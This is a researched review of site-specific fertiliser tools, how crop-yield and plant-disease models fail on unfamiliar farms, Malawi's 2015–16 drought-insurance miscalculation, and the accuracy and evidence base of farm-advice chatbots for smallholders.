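African farmers often get a blanket recommendation, a single fertiliser rate for a large area. In northern Nigeria it is 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare, although farmers there typically apply 40 to 50 kg. Fields differ enough to make a single rate wasteful. In trials by Rurinda and colleagues in the Nigerian state of Kaduna, nitrogen raised yields by 1.4 to 3.8 tonnes among the middle half of fields. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict which fields will respond well.

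Schut and Giller, in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream*, argue that soil tests cannot do this. Using what they considered conservative estimates of the errors in field sampling and soil analysis, they calculated how far these errors would shift the recommendation. For a single composite sample, which mixes soil from several spots, the 90 percent interval was 86 to 186 kg per hectare for nitrogen, 0 to 58 kg for phosphorus and 38 to 114 kg for potassium. In the invented example, applying 50 kg too much nitrogen would turn the small farm's gain of 100 kg of grain into a loss of about 50 kg.

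Soil maps avoid the cost of sampling each field but contain errors. Takoutsing, Heuvelink and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and mapping maize yields and making fertilizer recommendations*, mapped soil in the highlands of western Cameroon and fed the maps into QUEFTS, a model that estimates the nutrients a crop needs. They ran it once with the mapped values and many times with values drawn from the range of uncertainty around them. On average, the repeated runs recommended up to 59 kg less nitrogen than the single run. The errors do not cancel out because the model's output does not rise in a straight line with its inputs. Each cell of the map also covers 6.25 hectares, several times the size of most smallholdings.

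Nutrient Expert, a phone and computer tool for extension agents, avoids soil tests altogether. The agent asks about past yields, manure, fertiliser and the risk of drought or flooding, and notes the soil's colour and texture. The tool then estimates two yields, one with ample nutrients and one without added nitrogen, and calculates

nitrogen needed = (yield with ample nutrients − yield without nitrogen) ÷ extra grain per kilogram of nitrogen

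If nitrogen would add 2,000 kg of grain, at 20 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen, the tool recommends 100 kg of nitrogen. This formula doesn't include prices, so the tool compares profits in a separate step. Its developers calibrated it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania with 735 on-farm trials, leaving out one nutrient at a time. RiceAdvice, an app from the Africa Rice Center, likewise bases its advice on a farmer's previous yield and budget.

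Both tools have had trials on farms. Rurinda and colleagues laid out side-by-side plots with different recommendations. Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice*, randomised 99 Nigerian villages and had farmers manage their own fields. *One Size Fits All?* reports a randomised trial of RiceAdvice in Nigeria, and Chivenge, Zingore and colleagues (2022) give further results from it in *Progress in research on site-specific nutrient management for smallholder farmers*.

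| Trial | Comparison | Difference in yield | Difference in profit or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrient Expert, plots on 101 Nigerian fields | Plots with the blanket rate | Not significant | +$30 per hectare |
| Nutrient Expert, 792 Nigerian households | Villages given the blanket rate | Up to +18% | Up to +18% |
| RiceAdvice, advice only | Control group | +7% | +10% |
| RiceAdvice, advice and the fertiliser itself | Control group | +20% | +23% |

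These gains are compatible with Schut and Giller's argument. Schut and Giller asked how precisely a soil sample can determine the rate for one field, while the trials measured whether farmers do better on average with advice that uses no soil sample. Many farmers start so far from the best rate that even rough advice could help them.

The side-by-side plots are the best test of the tailored rate itself because only the amounts of nutrients differed. Rurinda and colleagues applied nitrogen to all the fertilised plots on the same three-part schedule and placed it in the same way. In Nigeria, Nutrient Expert's plots yielded about as much as those with the blanket rate, with fertiliser that cost $77 less per hectare. Most of the reduction was in phosphorus and potassium. The tool's nitrogen recommendations hardly varied between fields in the other two countries, ranging from 120 to 130 kg in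 Ethiopia and from 100 to 110 kg in Tanzania. In Nigeria, its net returns averaged 97 percent of those from soil-test advice.

In the village trial, trained extension agents gave farmers more than a fertiliser rate. They also explained when and where to apply it and what return to expect, and told one group how that return varies with maize prices. The control villages received only the blanket rate. Farmers who got the tool's advice used up to 18 percent more nutrients. If they had been applying 45 kg of nitrogen, an extra 18 percent would be 8 kg, which would produce roughly 150 to 220 kg of grain at the average responses in Rurinda and colleagues' Nigerian trials. An 18 percent gain on a yield of 2.2 tonnes is about 400 kg. Better timing, placement or balance of nutrients may explain the rest, and much of that advice was the same for every farmer who received it.

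Maertens and colleagues note that total fertiliser use in the rice trial did not change significantly, although the types used did. The 7 percent gain from advice alone therefore probably came from using fertiliser better. The gain nearly tripled when farmers also received the fertiliser, so getting hold of it may have been the main obstacle for many of them. To isolate the value of tailoring, a trial would need to give every farmer the same visits and help with timing and placement, and vary only whether the rate was specific to the field.

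Chivenge and colleagues, some of whom work for the organisation behind RiceAdvice, report that site-specific advice raised maize yields by 69 percent over farmers' usual practice but only 4 percent over blanket advice. The 69 percent is an average across 17 sites in Nigeria and two in Ethiopia. At the Nigerian sites, the plots that followed the tool received 133 kg of nitrogen per hectare and the farmers' plots received 60 kg, so much of the gain may come from using more fertiliser. The 4 percent figure is more relevant to a farmer who already has a blanket recommendation.

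Remote farms may also do worse than those in these trials. Rurinda and colleagues chose areas within three hours of an urban market, where fertiliser is probably cheaper and maize easier to sell. All the rice studies Chivenge and colleagues reviewed were on irrigated land. They also warn that very acid soil, a shortage of some other nutrient or late weeding can stop a crop from responding to the recommended fertiliser.

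### Farms that use manure

On a mixed farm, livestock supply some of the nutrients that a tool would otherwise recommend buying. Manure builds up unevenly, so two neighbouring fields with the same soil type can need very different amounts of fertiliser. Most of the Midwest trials followed a soybean crop, which leaves little nitrate in the soil. Ransom and colleagues suggest that nitrate tests before planting may work better on manured fields than they did in those trials. For African smallholders, *Is soil analysis data of real value for smallholder farmers?* argues that a soil test at best confirms that manured fields are much better than the others, which farmers already know.

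A tool can obtain that knowledge by asking, as Nutrient Expert does, but the person using it has to be able to change the plan. In the English trials, Wang and colleagues recorded 17 occasions when a plan had to change to suit the farm. The changes involved wet fields, machinery, budgets and protein, and none concerned how the crop responds to nitrogen. In one case, manure and slurry replaced bought fertiliser, so the language model removed phosphorus, potassium and sulphur from the plan. On another occasion, it applied rules for animal-feed wheat to a farm growing wheat for bread, and the agronomist caught the mistake the same day. A smallholder with no agronomist to check the plan could leave one strip of the field without nitrogen and compare the harvests, much as Nutrient Expert's developers did in their trials.

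## Do crop forecasts and disease detectors carry over to unfamiliar farms?

Crop forecasts and disease detectors are usually less accurate on farms unlike those in their training data, and sometimes less accurate than a simple guess. Published accuracy figures often don't show this, because many developers test a model on randomly chosen cases from the same places as its training data. Testing on whole regions or countries missing from the training data is more realistic, and it also shows where a model carries over well.

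### Why a random test split flatters a model

The simplest way to test a model is on a random holdout, cases that its developers set aside at random before training. Suppose a company is building software to detect lameness in dairy cows, and has 50 video clips of each of 1,000 cows on ten farms. If it sets aside a random fifth of the clips for the test, practically every cow in the test will also appear in about 40 training clips. The model can then score well by recognising individual lame cows, which won't help on a new farm with different cows.

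Setting aside whole cows prevents this, but the training data will still include every farm's floor, breed and camera angle. To test how the model would do for a new customer, the company has to set aside a whole farm. It would train the model on nine herds, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until it had tested on each herd once. The spread of the ten results would show how much accuracy could vary between customers. Adding clips from the same herds would make each result more precise, but the company would need more herds to learn how the model does on other kinds of farm.

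The same problem affects crop forecasts. When Adjei picked test fields at random from all five African countries, the models explained 17 to 30 percent of the variation in maize yield. They explained none of it when Adjei tested them on a country left out of training.

Much of the apparent skill in the random test may have come from telling the countries apart. Average yields differ so much between these countries that a model could explain about 27 percent of the variation just by predicting each country's average. Such a model could not distinguish a good field in Rwanda from a poor one, and it would have no average to use for a sixth country.

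### Holding out one African country at a time

The share of variation that a model explains is its R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each yield and the average yield in the test data)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the test data's average has an R² of 0. A negative R² means the model's total squared error is larger than it would be if the model always predicted that average, and R² has no lower limit. The comparison is demanding because nobody knows the test data's average in advance.

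In Adjei's test on held-out countries, R² ranged from −0.09 to −0.03. The typical error (root-mean-square error) was about 1,850 to 1,910 kg per hectare, compared with 1,530 to 1,660 kg in the random test. The models did worst in Rwanda, where every model's error was above 2,100 kg, more than half of the country's average yield. Guessing that average for every field would have given a smaller error of 1,874 kg.

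Adjei also tested a naive forecast, which predicts the average yield of the other four countries for every field.

| Country held out | Average yield, kg per hectare | Average in the other four | Error of the naive forecast | R² of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1,256 | 3,034 | 2,157 | −2.12 |
| Malawi | 1,918 | 3,041 | 1,768 | −0.68 |
| Rwanda | 3,993 | 2,505 | 2,392 | −0.63 |
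| Kenya | 3,278 | 2,627 | 1,719 | −0.17 |
| Tanzania | 3,255 | 2,638 | 1,779 | −0.14 |

If a forecast is the same for every field, its R² is minus the square of (difference between the forecast and the average yield ÷ standard deviation of the yields). In Nigeria, the naive forecast was 1,778 kg too high on average and the standard deviation was 1,222 kg, so its R² was −2.1.

The best satellite models had smaller errors than the naive forecast in every country, so some of what they learned carried over. But they too did worst in Nigeria and Rwanda, where yields differed most from those elsewhere, and best in Kenya and Tanzania, which have almost identical yield distributions. Five countries are too few to prove a pattern, and the Nigerian data were weaker because Adjei had to use regional statistics instead of measurements from individual fields. However, the models still predicted poorly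 when Nigeria was left out. In a check with ordinary satellite and rainfall data, R² for the remaining four countries was between −0.14 and −0.28.

If a forecast is wrong mainly about the general level of yields, someone who knows the local average can correct it by shifting it up or down. Adjei did not test this correction. The corrected forecast might be little better than the local average, because the models explained little beyond differences between countries.

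Adjei tried Prithvi, a model that IBM and NASA pre-trained on satellite images, mostly of North America, and found no clear advantage over simpler measurements from the same satellites. Adjei gave it one combined image per season, but Prithvi's developers designed it for a series of images.

Pre-trained models may be better at recognising a crop than at estimating its yield. *From General to Specialized* (Nedungadi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared two pre-trained models, Presto and Galileo, with a standard method. In identifying maize fields in Kenya, the pre-trained models had F1 scores of about 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the standard method. F1 has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the maize fields and is usually right when it labels a field as maize. In estimating maize yields in Spain, the pre-trained models had errors of 29 and 31 percent, compared with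 14 percent for the standard method. Much of that gap arose because the standard method used more kinds of data, but when it had the same temperature and rainfall data as the pre-trained models, its error was still slightly lower than theirs, at 27 percent.

### Moving between US regions

Forecasts also fail when models are applied to a different region of the United States, so poor records are not the only reason for these failures. Chakravarty (2025) tested two deep-learning models on maize and soybean yields in about 1,200 counties, grouped into seven farming regions, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*. When the models were tested on a region left out of training, R² was often negative.

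The table shows maize results for one of the models, GNN-RNN, which uses several years of weather data and information from neighbouring counties. It compares GNN-RNN's errors when trained in the test region with its errors when trained in the Heartland, the centre of US maize growing. Errors are in bushels per acre (one bushel per acre is about 63 kg per hectare).

| Test region | Error when trained in the same region | Error when trained in the Heartland | Increase |
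|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi Portal | 31.0 | 32.4 | 5% |
| Eastern Uplands | 26.7 | 33.1 | 24% |
| Prairie Gateway | 42.9 | 56.2 | 31% |
| Northern Crescent | 24.4 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Northern Great Plains | 21.7 | 32.2 | 49% |
| Southern Seaboard | 25.1 | 49.7 | 98% |

The Heartland model worked almost as well in the Mississippi Portal as a local one, but its error in the Southern Seaboard was twice that of a local model. Even the local model did badly in the Prairie Gateway. Chakravarty suggests several reasons, including a dry climate, sparse yield records, and irrigation that the models did not account for. A farmer there would need better data as well as a locally trained model.

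A model that loses little accuracy in a new region can still be less accurate there than one that loses more. When Chakravarty trained on three regions and tested on a fourth, GNN-RNN's errors were 3 to 59 percent higher than those of a version trained in the test region. For MMST-ViT, which also uses satellite images, the increase was only 1 to 19 percent. But MMST-ViT was less accurate than GNN-RNN in every test, so its smaller losses partly reflect how poorly it did in familiar regions. These are errors in county averages, and errors for single farms would probably be larger because averaging smooths out the differences between fields.

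### Forecasting from a short record

Holding out years tests whether a model can forecast a season it has not seen. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* (Fofanah, 2026) did this with Sierra Leone's national rice yields from 2000 to 2024. Fofanah trained models on the years up to 2017 to predict 2018, then added 2018 to predict 2019, and so on through 2024. The simplest baseline predicted that each year's yield would equal the previous year's.

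| Information used | Typical error, kg per hectare |
|---|---|
| Rainfall and temperature | 284 to 384 |
| Last year's yield, repeated | 428 |
| Crop statistics, rainfall and temperature | 440 to 458 |
| Crop statistics | 469 to 536 |

The best weather-based model had an error a third lower than that of a forecast that simply repeated last year's yield. Adding 35 crop statistics made the model less accurate, because about 20 years of data are too few for so many inputs. A farmer with a short record faces the same problem if they put every measurement they have into a model.

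An earlier version of the study reported an R² of 0.96. Fofanah traced this to several mistakes, including splitting the test data randomly and using the same year's total cereal statistics as an input. Rice makes up about 90 percent of Sierra Leone's cereals, so that input almost revealed the value the model was supposed to predict.

The weather-based model failed in the worst year. Rice yields fell to 786 kg per hectare in 2018, when the model predicted about 1,390 kg. Using the previous year's yield as the forecast would have been more accurate. Fofanah attributes the collapse to disruption after the Ebola epidemic and poorer access to fertiliser, which rainfall data do not measure. Seven test years are also too few to be sure how large the improvement is. Rainfall in May and June was the most influential input, which suggests that an early warning is possible, but the tested model also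 used rainfall through October, so a forecast made in July might be less accurate.

### Carrying over decisions as well as forecasts

In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that learns to manage one crop system can manage another. They trained a small language model by trial and error to decide every few days whether to fertilise or irrigate simulated fields. The three simulators, which calculate how crops and soil respond to weather and management, differ in their equations, the information they provide and the actions they allow. The table shows maize profit on a scale where 0 is the profit from applying nothing and 1 is the profit from following a fixed set of agronomic rules.

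| Simulator used for the test | Untrained model | Trained on one other simulator | Trained on other tasks in all three | Trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSAT | 0.00 | 0.31 or 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| WOFOST | 2.33 | 1.94 or 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| Cycles | 0.98 | 0.85 or 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

In four of the six transfers between simulators, training on a different simulator was worse than no training. The other two transfers were to DSSAT, where the untrained model scored 0 only because it never gave its decisions in the required format. Training on a mixture of other tasks achieved 86 percent of the specialist's gain on DSSAT but was slightly worse than no training on the other two simulators.

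The model performed better in unusual weather in a familiar simulator, where it outperformed a conventional neural network in droughts and in wet, hot and cold seasons. Renaming its inputs also did little harm. But when Gui and colleagues removed the readings that show whether a crop needs water or nutrients, the model's score fell to 0.9, from between 4.4 and 5.4. A farm without soil sensors might therefore get much less benefit from such a tool. These experiments used a model with only 4 billion parameters and no real fields, so they show what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often it would.

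### Malawi's drought insurance in 2015–16

A model can also go wrong in a country it was set up for if farmers change what they plant. This happened in Malawi, where the error delayed a drought insurance payment by months.

African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union, provides drought insurance to governments through an affiliated company. It calculates payouts with a program called Africa RiskView, in three steps:

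1. The program uses satellite estimates of rainfall to check whether a reference crop got enough water over its growing period.
2. Where it did not, the program uses data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
3. It converts that number into the cost of helping them, and the government receives money if the cost is above a threshold set in the policy.

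Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for up to $30 million of cover in the 2015–16 season, according to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC) Formative Phase 1 Report* (2017), which the UK government commissioned. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) gives the threshold as 1.39 million people affected and a response cost of $58.58 million. Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity critical of this kind of insurance.

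Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May an assessment by the government, UN agencies and charities found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. Africa RiskView estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, so there was no payout. It also placed them in two central districts, although field studies showed that the south was worst hit.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the program had worked as designed and that its satellite data agreed with rain gauges. ARC and researchers from a university in Lilongwe found the error by surveying households. The program assumed that farmers grew maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, but many had switched to a variety that matures in 90. Reeves puts the share of short-season maize at 60 percent. A shorter season leaves less time for later rain to make up for a dry spell, and the rains of 2015–16 were especially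 bad for the short-season crop.

With the crop corrected, the estimate rose to about 2 million people. On 14 November 2016, ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million. According to Reeves, the money arrived in January 2017, eight months later than Malawi had planned, and the full cost of the drought response was about $395 million.

This was a concept shift, since the same rainfall now led to a smaller harvest. Neither better rainfall data nor checking the program against past droughts would have revealed it. Reeves reports that ARC's own interim analysis suggested the team had focused on reproducing past droughts and overlooked what farmers were currently growing. A survey of seed sales or a few hundred households before the season might have caught the error. A farmer can make a similar check by asking which variety and planting date a tool assumes.

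Not everyone accepts that the maize variety was the main cause. e-Pact found that many of the people it interviewed in Malawi were unconvinced. Reeves reports that in an earlier ARC analysis, changing the variety raised the estimate, but not by enough to trigger a payout. Reeves also criticises the program for leaving out food prices, the effects of the previous bad harvest and the timing of dry spells within the season. VOA reports that ARC's insurance company rejected ActionAid's findings. The corrected estimate of 2 million people was still far below 6.5 million, but the larger figure counted everyone who could not meet their food needs, and whether they can depends on more than one season's rain.

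Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17 but later rejoined the scheme. It received $11.2 million after the 2023–24 drought, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*. It received about $3.4 million in July 2025, according to African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025).

### Plant disease in the laboratory and the field

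Software that identifies plant diseases from photographs has long been less accurate on unfamiliar images. Much of the research uses PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,309 laboratory photographs in 38 classes (*Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection*, 2025). In a 2016 test, a model trained on PlantVillage correctly classified about 99 percent of other photographs from the collection, but only about 31 percent of photographs from elsewhere (*Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*).

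The gap remains ten years later. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026), a model trained on PlantVillage had an F1 score of 98.9 percent on PlantVillage photographs but 11.5 percent on PlantDoc, a collection of about 2,600 photographs taken in natural conditions with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light.

Unfamiliar images explain only part of that drop. A model trained on PlantDoc itself scored 57.4 percent on other PlantDoc photographs, so roughly 41 of the 87 points lost reflect photographs that are harder to classify and far fewer to learn from. The other 46 reflect training on laboratory photographs. Models trained on field photographs carried over somewhat better to laboratory photographs than laboratory-trained models did to field photographs, which is a reason to prefer an app whose developers collected images on working farms.

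*TinyCNN* (2026) investigated why accuracy falls by using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's answer. As accuracy dropped from PlantVillage to PlantDoc, the influential areas moved from the leaf to the background. If the background is a large part of the problem, photographing a leaf against a plain surface might help, but it would not correct for differences in crop variety or disease stage.

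Developers can also combine laboratory and field photographs, as *Mobile-Friendly Deep Learning for Plant Disease Detection* does. But a random test split of the combined collection would still test the model on photographs from the sources it was trained on. Testing on a separate collection is also difficult because collections often define diseases differently, as *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) points out. Mismatched labels, as well as wrong diagnoses, may then lower a model's score.

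Retraining on some local images may recover much of the lost accuracy. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on PlantVillage rose from 54.2 to 82.7 percent after further training on a tenth of the collection. The study deserves some caution because it also reports a result for cotton diseases in PlantVillage, which has no cotton. Even if the accuracy gain is real, it required more than 5,000 labelled photographs, which a national extension service could collect but a single small farm could not.

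## How good is chatbot advice to smallholder farmers?

Chatbots answer general farming questions well, and most farmers surveyed would recommend them. They are less reliable on local facts, such as the right seed rate for a region, and they rarely have enough information about a farmer's plot to fit their advice to it. Nobody yet knows whether they raise yields or incomes, because the large randomised trials are still running.

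### Where local facts get lost

A spoken question like the Embu bean farmer's passes through five steps, and local information can disappear at any of them. Collis and colleagues describe how this happened in the pilots in Kenya and Bihar.

1. Speech recognition can mistake one word for another. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as *mushraum*, which the software wrote as *machchharon*. The system then searched for advice on mosquitoes.
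2. Translation into English can change the meaning. Farmers spell the Hindi word for paddy rice in more than one way, and two of the best translation systems read some spellings as "money".
3. The document search may find nothing local. Most good material is in English, and it often lacks key local crops or practical advice for the region.
4. The language model can add claims that none of the documents contains.
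5. Spoken replies have to be short on phone services, so the answer may omit a condition such as "only if the soil is wet".

Chatbots work fairly well in Hindi, Swahili and English, but not in smaller languages. For Gikuyu, spoken in central Kenya, three organisations recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and built the best speech recognition model then available. But when they combined it with translation software, much of the meaning was lost, possibly because the two programs handled accent marks differently.

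Newer models still have a language gap. *NaijaFacts* (2026) put 100 questions about Nigerian statistics to six leading models, which were less accurate in Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá than in English. Two small models adapted to Nigerian languages did far worse, so training a model on a language does not by itself teach it local facts. Translating each question into English first, as most farm chatbots do, may avoid some of this loss but brings back the errors in step 2.

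### When to plant maize on one hillside

Suppose a farmer asks when to plant maize, and the chatbot finds a planting calendar for her county. The calendar assumes a variety that matures in 120 days at the local research station, where the average temperature is 21°C. Her plot is 500 metres higher and about 3°C cooler.

Maize grows very little below about 10°C, so agronomists estimate its progress by adding up each day's degrees above 10. At the station, the crop gains 11 a day and matures in 120 days, so it needs 1,320. On the hillside it gains only 8 a day, so it needs 165 days. If the rains last 130 days, the calendar works at the station but not on her plot, where she may need a faster-maturing variety rather than a different date.

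To give good advice, the chatbot would need several facts about her plot.

| What the chatbot must know | Why it matters | Where it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Location and altitude | Start of the rains, speed of growth | Phone location, or ask |
| Rain forecast | Risk that seedlings dry out | Weather service |
| Maize variety | Days to maturity | Ask |
| Soil moisture and drainage | Whether seed will sprout or rot | Sensor, or ask |
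| Crop now on the plot | When the land will be free | Ask |
| Seed, money and labour available | Whether she can replant if the rains fail | Ask |

Some services already look up some of the details a farmer leaves out. Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, can add the user's crop, location and local weather to its search. But according to Collis and colleagues, language models still need to get better at asking farmers for missing information.

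Developers can also overlook the problem when they judge how clear farmers' questions are. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate more than 20,000 questions for clarity on a scale of 1 to 3. "When is the time to plant corn?" got the top mark, although it names no place, season or variety. The rating measured whether the software could identify what the farmer wanted to know, which takes much less information than answering the question.

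### What farmers think of the services

The largest satisfaction study of the Kenya and Bihar pilots covered more than 800 farmers. It used the net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or less. The chatbots averaged about 60, while other digital farm services had averaged 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men.

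Among the same farmers, those who would not recommend a service mostly complained that its information was incomplete or irrelevant. A third found the information hard to understand, and half of those who had not acted on it said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. About 30 percent of the farmers had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, so less educated farmers may find the services harder to use than these results suggest.

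Farmers' satisfaction with a chatbot's advice is weak evidence that the advice is accurate, because farmers who ask for advice often can't tell whether it is right. Some Farmer.Chat users tested its advice on a small part of their land before sharing it with neighbours.

### Good general agronomy, patchy local facts

An early test showed strengths and weaknesses in ChatGPT's advice. For *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) collected 32 questions from rice farmers in Kano State, Nigeria. In August 2023 they put the questions to ChatGPT and six extension agents. Four local rice experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them. ChatGPT averaged 3.8, while the agents averaged 3.2 without reference materials and 3.3 with them.

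ChatGPT did worst on questions with specific local answers. It recommended 80 to 120 kg of seed per hectare for transplanted rice, whereas an agent gave the local rate as 35 to 40 kg. It suggested planting the dry-season crop in November or December instead of late January or early February, and described financial support that was not available. The comparison favoured ChatGPT in two ways. Its answers averaged 335 words and the agents' about 10, so the experts could probably guess which was which. The researchers also added the location and type of rice farming to every question, which a farmer might not do.

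In another 2023 test, on weed control for Nigerian cassava farmers, the answers were not technically wrong, but they were too generic or recommended products that farmers might not be able to afford (Koo, Devare and King, *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*).

Today's models answer most general agronomy questions accurately. In AI AgriBench's *A domain-grounded benchmark for reliable agricultural question answering*, several systems scored above 95 percent for accuracy on 416 questions that experienced agronomists had checked. Adding a document search barely helped. Scores were similar on questions from documents published after the models' training, so the models were not just repeating text they had seen.

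But AI AgriBench provides little evidence about the quality of local advice. Its questions come from US university publications, and its developers instructed the software that drafted them to avoid references to particular regions. This version also leaves out choosing seed and products, and decisions that depend on a farm's own data. Its results suggest that a model could explain why altitude slows maize, but not that it could give the right planting date for a Kenyan hillside.

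Models did much worse when researchers checked their answers for the specific facts that local experts would include. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) broke experts' answers for Bihar into single facts, such as a urea dose and the day to apply it, and checked how many appeared in models' answers to 1,197 questions.

| Model | Answer addresses the question | Experts' facts included |
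|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 94% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93% | 42% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on local facts | 88% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, trained on local facts | 89% | 51% |

An expert's answer contained about nine facts on average, and GPT-4o Mini typically gave two or three of them before training. An answer that leaves out facts may still be correct, and some of the gain from training may come from learning which facts these particular experts tend to include. The models are also old, and newer ones may contain more information about Bihar. Even after training, GPT-4o Mini did worst on harvest timing, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

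*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested six models on farming questions in Bengali, using 284 Bangladeshi government publications. Without the documents, no model was reliable, whatever its size. Even when given the correct passage, in 4 to 7 percent of cases the models gave chemical advice that the passage did not support. Such an error about pesticides could ruin a crop or injure someone.

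A chatbot can also repeat a document faithfully and still give the farmer wrong advice. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues report that nearly 80 percent of Farmer.Chat's answers scored high for faithfulness, meaning their claims matched the retrieved text. If the search returns planting dates for another county, an answer that repeats them still scores high for faithfulness.

### Does the advice fit the farm?

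There is much less evidence on whether the advice suits a particular farm. For the Kenya and Bihar pilots, agronomists wrote 114 reference questions and answers, then rated several models' answers. They rated all the models highly, with no significant differences between them. A question with the same correct answer for every farm cannot test whether a chatbot adapts its advice. Collis and colleagues also found it hard to write worthwhile questions of this kind, because so much depended on what the farmer had grown before, how much fertiliser was already on the field and what the farmer could afford.

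Connecting a model to local data can help. *AgroAskAI* (2025) compared ChatGPT with a system that could look up weather data. In 20 trials, ChatGPT gave average rainfall three times, while the connected system gave it 16 times. This shows that the connected system usually included the data in its answers, but not that its advice was right.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) connected soil sensors to a WhatsApp chatbot. In one message, the chatbot told a cotton farmer that soil moisture had fallen to 30 percent, that no rain was due for five days and that the field needed water by the next evening. Farmers had largely abandoned a dashboard within two weeks, but they used the chatbot almost daily for 15 days. The trial measured use, and a longer one would be needed to show whether interest lasted.

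*Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) combines a small language model with local soil profiles, weather records and a crop simulator to advise on maize. The paper compares this advice with standard regional recommendations over 11 seasons in two parts of South Asia, but only in simulation. The simulated soil always matches the profile the system uses, which may not be true on a real farm.

### No answer yet on yields and incomes

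Three large randomised trials will measure what happens on real farms.

| Trial | Size | What it compares | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 600 villages, 3,000 farmers | Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both or neither | March 2027 |
| Nigeria | 240 villages, 1,680 households | Chatbots with and without information on risk | December 2027 |
| Ethiopia | 317 villages, about 2,600 households | Farmer.Chat for extension agents, for agents and farmers, or for neither | January 2028 |

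*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025), a study in Kenya, lists farmers' knowledge and practices as main outcomes and productivity and income as secondary ones. The Nigerian trial in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) gives every group a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one is better than having none.

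According to *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), the Ethiopian trial can reliably detect only a rise in farm revenue of about 21 percent or more. It could easily miss a gain the size of the one in Nigeria, where the RiceAdvice app's advice alone raised profits by about 10 percent.

Larger gains appear in reports without a clear comparison group. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits the Virtual Agronomist with raising yields 1.6 times and profits up to 4.7 times, but does not explain how these gains were measured. Farmers who choose such a service may differ from those who don't, and may also buy more fertiliser.

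Trials of older digital services give some reason for optimism. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials of text messages, recorded calls and videos in eight countries, and an analysis that found higher yields overall, though some services had little effect. Most of the services sent content that people had written in advance, so they avoided the risk of invented advice but could not answer every question.

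### Judging the model, the system and the process

A chatbot can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so researchers have proposed testing three levels separately. The proposal came out of a November 2025 webinar at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) with members of AGX, a community working on AI for small farms. *Beyond the model*, by Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues, describes the levels, and the last column applies them to the hillside question.

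| Level | What to assess | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Knowledge and reasoning | Does the model know that maize matures more slowly at altitude? |
| System | Usefulness and ease of use in the field | Does the service learn where the plot is and recognise the variety's name? |
| Process | Governance, risk control and the role of experts | Who updates the planting calendar and deals with reported errors? |

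Precision Development, a non-profit that advises farmers by phone, found that users of one of its apps couldn't find the buttons for temperature, price and language because they tapped the text labels instead of the icons. A quiz would not reveal this system-level problem.

Experts can catch mistakes in a chatbot's advice, but checking it takes up their time. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and Ofori, 2026) therefore assesses a Ghanaian advisory system partly by how much work it creates for the experts who supervise it. This workload matters where extension agents are already scarce.

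Kpodo and colleagues also want results broken down by gender and social group, because a service can score well on average even if few women can use it. They suggest indicators such as trust, adoption and farmers' control over decisions, but not yield or income, so a service could pass at all three levels without making anybody better off. The randomised trials are therefore still necessary.

### What a stronger model can and cannot fix

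For many farmers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no adviser, so advice that is right most of the time could be a large improvement, provided the errors are not dangerous. The World Bank says that combining AI with human advice can cut the annual cost per farmer from about $5 to under $1. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in some areas social and religious rules prevent women from speaking freely with men outside their families, and a phone service could help there. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that more than a million farmers now use Farmer.Chat.

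Stronger models should make fewer errors in speech recognition, translation and general agronomy. They may also supply more local facts, if somebody has published them. But no model can infer from the question alone which variety a farmer has bought or whether her field drains well.

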